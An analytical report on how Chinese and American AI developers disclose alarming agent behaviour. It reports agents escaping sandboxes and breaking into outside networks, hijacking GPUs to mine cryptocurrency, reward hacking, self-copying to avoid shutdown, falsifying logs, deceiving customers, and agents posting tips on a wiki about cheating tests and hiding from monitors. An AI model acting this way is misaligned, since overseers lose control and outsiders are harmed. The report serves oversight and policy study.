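Chinese developers probably have no legal duty to report an alarming result from an internal test, but some have published such results anyway. Most of these admissions are in long technical papers that engineers write for other engineers. Universities and state-backed institutes have published many more findings, usually about models they did not build. As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that a Chinese developer's agent had broken into an outside organization's network, as agents from American developers had.

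### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

The most striking disclosure concerns ROME, an experimental agent that research teams linked to Alibaba built on one of the company's Qwen models. They trained it on programming tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and the training software adjusts it toward whatever scored well. ROME worked in sandboxes that were supposed to limit what it could access.

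*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced ROME, describes an urgent early-morning meeting after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the researchers' training servers. The traffic included probes of the company's internal network and what looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a badly configured server or a hacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. ROME's logs showed it starting the actions that led to the alerts.

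The agent had used some of the processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer, using a method that can bypass defenses against incoming traffic. Nobody had asked it to do either, and its tasks didn't require them. The researchers think such behavior can be a side effect of training that rewards an agent for results and lets it use tools freely.

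The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) goes further and says the agent apparently decided that extra computing power and money would help it finish its tasks. The passage in the paper contains no evidence of such a plan. It also doesn't give dates, the number of episodes or any information about the outside computer, so other researchers can't check the explanation.

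The team sorted the problems it found in its logs into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of limits that people had set, and behavior that was hard to trust or audit. It then wrote training examples in which an ordinary task tempted the model to do something unsafe, such as changing protected system files to finish a coding job, and paired them with examples of safe behavior. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the team tightened the restrictions on the model. The AZB's *Chinese AI Agents Show Deception and Safety Risks in Tests*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation, reports that security systems stopped the activity and that there was no sign the agent had established itself on the outside computer.

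The account was easy to miss because it appears in a subsection on training data and not in the abstract. The Block dates the paper to December and a revision to January, but the incident became widely known only in March 2026, when Alexander Long, the head of the AI company Pluralis, drew attention to it on the social network X. *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, carries the date of the press reports, March 7. The incident therefore seems to have been public for at least five weeks before the OECD recorded it.

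Two circumstances probably made it easier for the team to be candid. The alerts came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, so colleagues outside the team could have learned of the incident anyway. The researchers also earned some credit by presenting the episode as a discovery that justified their new safety data. A team that found the same behavior in the company's flagship model days before its launch would have had more to lose.

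### What developers admit and what they leave out

According to Colville, who read the technical papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026, all of these laboratories are struggling with reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task without doing it as intended. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, because more capable agents explore more aggressively. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek each described agents that looked for answers outside their sandboxes, using the network access the sandboxes allowed. DeepSeek gave the most detail and, according to The AZB, responded by tightening access controls.

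Companies choose which misbehavior to describe. MiniMax has written about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbot training, but hasn't said whether its agents try to leave their sandboxes. Moonshot wrote about how hard its agent was to control, but not about its tendency to look for answers outside the sandbox. The American start-up Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in August in a misconfigured sandbox that let it reach a list of websites, and the model went straight to GitHub.

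Moonshot may have thought this too trivial to mention, since the sandbox allowed the visit. But J. Prefecture's propaganda department made a similar omission when it sent the province many true complaints and left out others. Readers can easily assume that a candid paper is complete.

Developers also test each other. In late September, researchers at Alibaba Token Hub, the group that houses the company's AI units, compared its new Qwen3.8 model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. They found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to find answers. A company gains by publishing a rival's faults, but Alibaba's researchers also reported that Qwen3.8 made such attempts. They did not measure whether any attempts succeeded.

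DeepSeek has disclosed a poor safety result, but its reassurance about that result is doubtful. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that users got its model to break its safety rules up to three times as often as they did with comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. Staff of the China Media Project, a research group, tested the model on DeepSeek's own website, where that system was presumably running, and obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs within about five minutes.

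### Safety results for 31 releases out of 857

According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis researchers examined 857 models that the nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. They found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were available by the time the model launched. For 813 models, they found no safety disclosure at all.

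The count included only companies that had published a specific finding about a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A general statement that a company tests its models did not qualify. An account like the ROME paper's might not qualify either, because it describes an incident during training rather than a test result. The count could therefore miss some of the most alarming disclosures.

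The 3.6% probably makes the companies look more secretive than they are. According to the news site Arab48, the researchers did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that thoroughly tests one model and releases it in ten sizes would score 10%. The total also includes 116 research models. Because companies name and split their versions differently, SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the percentages to rank them.

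These objections don't explain another of its findings, that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model along with published tests for all three dangers that worry specialists most: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The researchers did not produce comparable figures for American companies.

Earlier promises of openness have done little to change this. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies from several countries made safety commitments. AI Frontiers' 2025 article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. DeepSeek also did not join the second round of a separate set of commitments among Chinese companies.

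AI developers have, on average, been disclosing less about their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates this disclosure, fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University commentary on the 2026 AI Index, a yearly statistical survey of the field. An average across all companies can't show whether Chinese firms do worse than others, but the decline makes secrecy seem less peculiar to the party-state.

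### Findings from institutes and universities

Researchers outside the companies publish far more. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's database listed over 700 technical safety papers by Chinese authors from April 2023 through November 2025, or about 22 a month.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory is the most prominent of the state-backed publishers. In 2025 it and Concordia AI issued a framework for managing the risks of advanced models, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that should stop development or release. In the laboratory's first tests under the framework, no model crossed a red line.

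Its next report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), is less reassuring about agents. Reward hacking and unsafe reuse of tools persisted at significant levels, and reminding an agent to behave safely gave only superficial protection. Removing flawed examples from the training data made models slightly more honest. The laboratory had more success against manipulation. One method reduced a model's influence on opinions by up to 62%.

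Fudan University in Shanghai drew attention in December 2024 with a study in which models from Meta and Alibaba copied themselves when instructed to. In a March 2025 follow-up, the researchers told a system powered by an Alibaba model that it could be replaced. According to The AZB, the system created a copy of itself in another computing environment, and the researchers also saw it try to devise ways to avoid shutdown. Both experiments took place in controlled settings, and no copy reached the wider internet.

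A Fudan team later built *AutoControl Arena*, a system that automatically generates test situations for agents. According to the newsletter's summary, weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate work.

Another 2026 paper, from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the telephone company China Mobile, tested ten leading models in dilemmas where the only way to finish a task was to do something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time. Agents that had reason to think they might be shut down falsified logs and hid errors. Better reasoning did not make the models behave better, but it shifted them from deception toward openly breaking rules and justifying it.

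The two papers seem to disagree about whether more capable agents hide what they do. The difference may come from the tests, since an agent that can invent a respectable reason for breaking a rule has less need to hide. The 65% figure comes from situations that researchers designed to provoke the behavior, so it doesn't predict how often an agent would misbehave in an office. But if a model can falsify logs, a developer who relies on those logs can be misled, just as a ministry can be misled by a mayor's figures.

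The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* describes a Reuters review of more than 200 documents, which found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits. In one, agents competed for a fictional customer's contract. The AZB reports that an Alibaba model made false claims in 88% of sessions, a DeepSeek model in 84% and a Moonshot model in 88%. It adds that deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points once the agents could learn from earlier rounds. That must refer to a different measure, because adding 20 points to 84% would give more than 100%. American models in the experiment behaved similarly.

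These researchers have little to lose by publishing. Most of them test models that other organizations built, and an alarming result can attract attention and funding. Their papers show that Chinese institutions can discuss deceptive AI in public, but not that a company would report alarming behavior in its own model.

The subject can be discussed within the Party too. On September 30, 2026, Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote about AI catastrophe in *Study Times*, a newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains officials. According to Colville's translation, Zeng warned that if the world continues to "cover up problems with information silos", a Chernobyl-scale AI disaster is only a matter of time. Zeng used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

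### Tests that end in a certificate

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under MIIT, runs the country's best-known government-backed safety tests. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, CAICT invites companies to register their models, tests them in June and July, and then issues certificates and publishes results. Most of the published results are anonymous.

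In July 2025, CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then known as Zhipu). It judged the risk "controllable" for one, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. The tests measured how securely the models write code, so they reveal little about deception, but they do show that a body under a ministry has publicly given poor marks to leading Chinese firms. All three companies have released the weights of many models, so CAICT may not have needed their cooperation.

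Other findings are published without the model's name. CAICT reported a 200% rise in the rate at which one Chinese model released in 2025 gave harmful answers when testers tried to induce them. Users can't tell which model to avoid, though CAICT presumably knows, and the ministry above it can ask. Anonymity gives companies a reason to take part, since a bad result does little harm to their public reputation, but it also puts them under less pressure to fix the problem.

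Until 2026, CAICT published little about loss of control. The second version of its benchmark, released on February 10, added tests for deception, loss of control and self-awareness. According to AI Safety in China, the categories announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. Its first-quarter results covered agents that run on phones and similar devices. The agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

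Registration is the weak point, because a company can decline to register a model it knows to be troublesome, or register a better one instead. Inspectors would learn more if they chose the models themselves and came without notice, or if companies had to submit every model above a certain capability.

### Evaluators who do not answer to a ministry

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* gives early findings from Concordia AI's platform, which tests leading Chinese and foreign models on a common scale. Within a year, the highest risk score that any model had reached rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose at first and later fell in some areas.

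Later results from the platform were worse. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. After launching a second version of the platform in July, it announced that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, according to AI Safety in China. The second version may have used different tests, so part of the rise may not reflect a change in the models.

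Concordia AI is independent of the developers, and it named the model families whose scores had risen. But it has ties to the state: it wrote its risk framework with the Shanghai laboratory, and in 2026 it joined a working group of TC260, the standards committee. These ties might soften its language, but they also give it a way to bring its findings to officials that a foreign critic would lack.

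Foreign governments also test Chinese models. In July 2026 the American standards agency, NIST (2026), published an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which found that the model may be more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaking and to attacks that take control of an agent. NIST also warned that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. An agency of a rival government has reasons to be critical, so its favorable finding deserves some weight.

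### The OpenClaw warnings

Chinese authorities can publicize an AI danger quickly when they want to. OpenClaw, a foreign agent program that users can give access to their files and accounts, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. On February 5, MIIT's vulnerability database carried a warning of "relatively high security risks" in some versions. In mid-March the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on websites could make the agent leak data, and that it could misread its user's intentions. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued a user guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a reference to the program's mascot.

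According to AI Safety in China, more than 100,000 WeChat users forwarded an article about the emergency team's warning. The authorities then issued guidance for companies and cloud providers, and an industry alliance began testing the platforms that hosted the agent.

These warnings are evidence that Chinese agencies are willing to warn the public about AI agents. They are weaker evidence about concealment, because few people had a reason to object to them. No provincial leader was responsible for OpenClaw, and no Chinese company had built it. The dangers were mostly familiar, such as malicious plug-ins and data leaks. A warning that a national champion's model had deceived its developers would be a harder test, and no Chinese regulator has publicly issued such a warning naming a domestic developer.

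### Has a Chinese agent broken into an outside network?

Reuters looked for an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, reviewing the documents and interviewing a dozen experts and people familiar with the Chinese industry. It found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Colville found none in the laboratories' technical papers, and no outside evaluator has produced any.

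ROME came closest, because it acted outside its intended limits and connected to an outside computer. But the researchers report no damage to anyone else, and the incident happened before 2026. An incident at Z.ai led to a security review, after which the company said it welcomed scrutiny, but Reuters did not count that incident as an escape.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's, because one might not have been made public. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not respond to Reuters' questions. Reuters also noted that Chinese companies have not faced the same public calls from whistleblowing employees and executives as American companies have.

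### What silence can mean

A Chinese developer may report nothing because nothing serious has happened. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American non-profit, told Reuters that the Chinese cases show the same warning signs American laboratories see, but in less capable systems. A weaker agent may try to escape its sandbox and fail.

Another possibility is that nobody looked for alarming behavior. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations at China's main AI conference, finds that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a legal obligation more than a research priority, and that the authorities mostly care about content. Several people told its researchers that American restrictions on computing power leave less of it for testing. Companies that want the restrictions lifted have a motive to make this argument, but testing and training do compete for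 the same processors.

A company may also test its models and keep the results private. A public DeepSeek document mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but according to Arab48, such descriptions of policy differ from a result that readers can match to a particular version of a model. Companies everywhere have ordinary reasons to withhold results, since a published weakness can help attackers and competitors. A company afraid of its regulator would also withhold them, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies.

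Some reports may go only to the state. According to an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, cited by ChinAI, China's regulation of its most advanced models depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". If this happens in practice, officials may know about incidents that the public has never heard of. They have not published the number of reports they receive.

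The ROME case suggests a further possibility, which is that a company has already published an incident and hardly anyone has noticed.

Silence is more reassuring when an incident would probably have become public. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that some Chinese developer had a serious incident with an AI agent this year. Hearing nothing should lower that estimate to about 4% if the public would hear about such an incident 90% of the time, but only to about 26% if the public would hear about it 20% of the time.

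A break-in at a foreign company is probably closer to the first case, and an alarming laboratory test closer to the second. The lack of news is therefore fairly good evidence that no Chinese agent has done noticeable damage to a foreign company, but very weak evidence about what Chinese developers have seen in their own tests.

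## Do developers in the United States disclose failures sooner?

Nobody has found a Chinese agent that broke into an outside network. Agents from four American developers did so in 2026, and enough dates are public to show how long each case took to come out. Most of the break-ins happened while companies were testing how well their models could hack. The table lists them in the order they happened, along with a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a publicly editable German wiki. Dates for the case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, are in Australian time; it was still June 18 in the United States when the agent got in.

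| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or a government | When the public heard | What brought it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google's three breaches | May | Late July | Date not public | September 18 | A press report |
| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | About two months, including June | Date not public | By September 7 | Early September | Outside researchers and a press report |
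| OpenAI's agent on a Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | OpenAI's own review, then the prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 16 from the victim, July 21 from OpenAI | The victim |
| Meta's breach | Date not public | Late July | Date not public | August 5 | A tester's notice and a press report |

The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases are the easiest to compare because they had the same cause. All three companies used Irregular, a firm that tests AI models' hacking skills, and some of its test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular told the developers about the breaches in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

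Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff found all three incidents by the next day and disclosed them publicly six days later.

Meta confirmed its breach on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) dates the news to August 6 and says the technology news site The Information reported it first. On either date, Meta confirmed it within about two weeks of Irregular's notice.

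Google made nothing public for about seven weeks, until The Wall Street Journal asked. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google thought the matter didn't warrant disclosure because its model had done no damage and had stopped once it recognized that the systems were real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its systems and pays them for it, but these three companies had invited nobody. Google informed the victims and the federal authorities, but the dates are not public, so the government may have known for weeks before the public did, as could easily happen under China's reporting rules.

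### How long developers took to notice, and to tell

Developers often took longer to notice a break-in than to disclose it. Anthropic took about three months to notice and Google about two. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of test and training runs. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in one day after the developer knew. The delay was six days in Anthropic's case, 43 in the Medicare case and about 50 in Google's.

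The Medicare agent had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12 but did not write to Services Australia, which runs the portal, until September 10, 29 days later. The email went to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the company took "way too long" to tell his government. OpenAI's delay was shorter than the 38 days for which Shijiazhuang's officials held back Sanlu's report, and less was at stake, because OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patients' records.

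The Australian government was not especially quick either. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public heard five days after that. Agency staff spent part of this time confirming the flaw and securing the portal. But the messages show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

In the Hugging Face case, a warning stayed inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on June 27 led its security staff to agents using an internal software server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 another alert showed that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline, added protections and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. The agents started breaking into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

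OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not see the significance of the message board at the time. If so, the warning did not get through to the leaders of an American company, even though nobody decided to hide it. But this is OpenAI's own account, and an innocent failure to understand is the explanation that suits the company best. It does concede that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

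An early announcement can also omit most of the information. OpenAI made its first statement a day after it linked its agents to the attack, but a week later Hugging Face, the victim, had published far more detail than OpenAI, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first statement, on August 26.

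### One victim's blog post

Almost every case in the table came to light after Hugging Face published a security notice on July 16. Hugging Face had stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 19 OpenAI noticed agents attacking its own systems, and the next day it found Hugging Face passwords among the files they had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords, and its records included the name of an OpenAI server.

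OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent at that point, because discovery was almost certain. Its announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Irregular's notices to the other developers followed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the wider review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach was also partly a response to the Hugging Face incident. The cases are therefore not separate examples of American companies admitting failures. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have traced it from its own alert, but it could then have chosen whom to tell.

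OpenAI was much slower in its other two cases, in which no victim is known to have traced the activity to the company. It took 29 days to tell Services Australia. The wiki's moderators had noticed the strange pages, but OpenAI did not publicly admit to that case until reporters had the story. The earlier model of reporting predicts this pattern, but the Hugging Face attack was also the most serious of the three, which is another reason to disclose it quickly. Anthropic fits the pattern less well, since it published within a week even though the two victims it reached had noticed nothing. It may have expected the story to come out through Irregular. Its account was also more favorable, because its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real, and Anthropic's statement draws several contrasts with OpenAI's case.

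### The other channels, and which of them China has

Victims in any country can also disclose an attack, but only if they notice it. Colville argues that a Chinese victim would be more likely than an American one to tell only the authorities. A foreign victim of a Chinese AI agent, however, could publish whatever it liked.

The press made the Google and wiki cases public and probably hastened Meta's statement. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant site about programming, to share tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. Moderators started deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers called the Nightingale collective reconstructed the events from the site itself. They noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities linked to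 OpenAI, which suggests that the company knew about it.

OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that does not fully address the claim about executives. The company also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behavior.

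Chinese journalists would find a story like this much harder to publish. Foreign reporters can investigate Chinese developers, as Reuters has done, but they depend on insiders willing to talk, and few Chinese employees have spoken out publicly. American employees can also put pressure on a company by resigning. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a fourth hacking incident after a researcher resigned over safety, though the resignation may not have caused the disclosure.

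Some outside investigators need a developer's permission to examine a failure. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack. They produced a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune, but OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. That left out the alerts of June 27 and July 5, so the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of them. Fortune also reports that the researchers had only a few days at OpenAI's offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Fortune that such groups have to stay on good terms with the companies they investigate because they depend on those companies for access.

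Other investigators can find failures without asking the company. Transluce, an AI research lab, used data on the open web to trace agents that appeared to come from OpenAI. It found a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used public pages of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. Transluce brought some of its findings to OpenAI, and also found misbehavior it could not clearly attribute to any company.

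Chinese evaluators such as Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory have published tests of models but no investigations of a developer's incident. However, if a Chinese AI agent left traces on foreign websites, groups like Nightingale and Transluce could follow them without Beijing's permission.

The British government's AI Security Institute can also work across borders, since it can test any Chinese model whose weights are public. In the week of OpenAI's disclosure, the institute published research in which every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Such tests show how a model tends to behave but not what happened inside a company, and they can't cover Chinese models that developers keep closed.

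Legislators had mixed success in obtaining information. After the Hugging Face attack, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and the company refused to answer. Ryan promised hearings if their party, then in the minority, won the House of Representatives in November. In Australia, one senator's request led a minister to release almost 100 pages of correspondence, which revealed delays by both the government and OpenAI. China has no opposition party whose legislators could make such a request. Its central government can demand such documents, but it has little reason to publish any that embarrass it.

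### What the law required

No US law required these disclosures. Nolan found none that required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told her that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover them.

California's law on the most capable models, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company could easily conclude that a worrying internal result doesn't meet those conditions. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72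 hours.

The US government has also arranged voluntary reviews of new models before release. Chatham House points out that these would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened in private research before any review was due.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. According to Nolan, it requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within 15 days, or two days in the most severe cases. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by consequences such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure, so an alarming test that harms nobody would probably not qualify. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. The EU may therefore have known about the wiki before the public did, and outsiders can't check whether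 OpenAI met the deadline.

Chinese law sets a shorter deadline for incidents that cause large losses, giving most companies four hours to report them. Like the American and European rules, it mostly does not cover alarming results from internal tests. OpenAI has voluntarily tried to fill part of this gap. According to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI says models engaged with US govt sites in 'unexpected ways'*, it has introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehavior and published six incident reports. OpenAI can change the framework whenever it likes, so the test will be whether it publishes the reports it finds hardest to disclose.

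### Lags exist only for known cases

Companies that answer to customers and investors have their own reasons to delay disclosure, since admitting a break-in can invite lawsuits and put off buyers. Sometimes a company benefits from disclosing early, either because it looks responsible or, as some cynics suggested after the Hugging Face attack, because it advertises how powerful its models are. These incentives don't depend on the political system, and Alibaba and Moonshot presumably face them too.

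The table also omits every incident that has not yet become public. Suppose agents carry out ten break-ins in each of two countries. In the first, outsiders expose nine, after an average of 60 days. In the second, only one becomes public, after five days, because it did too much damage to hide. Comparing the known cases would suggest that break-ins come to light 12 times as fast in the second country, even though nine of its ten remain secret.

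The American delays look long partly because reporters and outside researchers exposed cases that might otherwise have stayed hidden. China has no known break-in of this kind, so there is no Chinese delay to compare with them.

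## Does the lesson from epidemics and statistics carry over to AI?

Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that the lesson does carry over to AI. The magazine Foreign Affairs published their article six months after ChatGPT's release, when both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. They had no Chinese AI accident to cite, so they reasoned from how the party-state had handled other disasters.

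Drexel and Kelley write that when an accident reaches the news in the United States, the public becomes more alert and safety rules tend to improve. In China the state keeps most accidents out of the media and often falsifies death tolls, so the public can't demand changes and the government doesn't have to make any. Companies that escape blame stay careless, and the same kind of accident happens again. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia" and think it sets in even when a scandal gets out. After the melamine scandal of 2008 and the 2011 collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou, where the wreckage was buried, the authorities found people to blame and announced reforms, but Drexel and Kelley think safety improved little.

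People who seldom hear of such failures have less reason to fear new technology. Drexel and Kelley cite surveys in which nearly four in five Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The Chinese government also wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley expect a challenger to take more risks than the leader. When something does go wrong, officials hide the early signs to protect their jobs. Local officials did this for years in the 1990s while people caught HIV from contaminated blood, and many of those officials were later promoted.

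*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a CNAS report by Drexel and Caleb Withers, repeats the claim more formally. It finds an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will start in China and attributes this to the Party's push to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises and its censorship of accidents.

### Four claims in one argument

The argument combines four claims: censorship keeps the state from learning, officials hide early warnings, people in China take AI's dangers lightly, and accidents there will therefore be worse than elsewhere.

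The Chinese state has evidently learned a good deal from its failures. After SARS it built a national reporting system, it replaced cities' own pollution readings with automatic monitors, and it responded faster in 2020 than in 2003. But it was much slower to address the reasons officials had kept quiet. The authorities also blocked the issue of Caijing that discussed the government's handling of SARS, and this censorship seems to have kept the explanation that embarrassed officials most from public scrutiny.

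AI developers can also learn from other countries' accidents. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes how Chinese outlets translate foreign essays on AI risk. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, published almost all of an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but dropped the paragraph that named the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Another translation replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". The outlets may have censored themselves without being ordered to. Chinese engineers can therefore read about deceptive models in some detail, but they might never read about a domestic failure that officials helped to hide.

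The claim that officials hide early warnings has the best support. The evidence is stronger than the examples Drexel and Kelley chose, because J. Prefecture's emails and the Qing memorials give rates of concealment. But those rates are for officials, and the first people to see an AI failure usually work for a private company.

The claim about attitudes has held up less well. Surveys of the public are weak evidence of what engineers think, and someone who expects AI to do more good than harm may still want it tested. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "significant shift" over two years in how people in China's AI sector discussed safety. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel said that Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral, and Kelley wondered whether Beijing's support for standards was "all for show". According to headlines in Concordia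 AI's newsletter, China's AI regulator has since raised loss of control as a risk and ByteDance has set up a new safety department. But Chinese AI companies have published few safety results, which still fits Drexel and Kelley's doubts.

The comparison with other countries is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose American developers have ten serious failures a year and leave 20% uncorrected, while Chinese developers have four and leave 50% uncorrected. Each country then has two uncorrected failures a year, even though concealment is much worse in China. Nobody knows the real numbers, but every AI agent known to have broken into an outside organization in 2026 came from an American developer. Drexel and Kelley support their claim about authoritarian states with a list of disasters from Chernobyl to COVID-19, but the list leaves out accidents that such states handled well and accidents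 that democracies handled badly.

The CNAS report's conclusion also depends partly on how it defines a catastrophe. An event counts as one if it demands the highest level of state response and the state at first cannot manage the effects or mismanages them. A government with a poor record in emergencies will therefore have more catastrophes even if its companies have no more accidents than anyone else's.

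### Stricter rules, and a race on both sides

Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objections that China regulates AI more than the United States does and that it lags in the most advanced and therefore riskiest systems. They answered that China's rules mainly keep companies obedient, and that a Chinese company can copy a foreign model and remove its safeguards.

They were largely right about the rules. The 2023 measures on generative AI mostly concern forbidden content, and no Chinese rule clearly requires a developer to report a deceptive model. But a regulator that already keeps a register of AI services and can question a company's staff could apply those powers to loss-of-control risks much faster than a government starting from nothing. Singer and colleagues called the founding of China's AI safety association a pivotal moment, though they expected it to face substantial obstacles at home.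 The argument that Chinese models lag behind has become less reassuring as those models have improved. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a sandbox in a British government test, although Alex Mallen of Redwood Research still describes the Chinese systems as less capable.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that American technologists use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards than engineers accept for nuclear plants. They write about American military AI and don't discuss how Chinese companies report failures. If they are right, the belief that China will cut corners on safety may lead Americans to do the same. Drexel and Kelley urge American companies and the government to do more on safety, but others can still use their conclusion to argue for speed.

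### How an AI failure differs from an outbreak

An epidemic becomes hard to hide as it spreads. SARS reached Hong Kong and the new coronavirus reached Thailand, where Chinese officials could not conceal them. A bad result in an internal AI test produces no patients for outsiders to notice, so the chance that it comes out may be close to zero, which makes concealment much more tempting.

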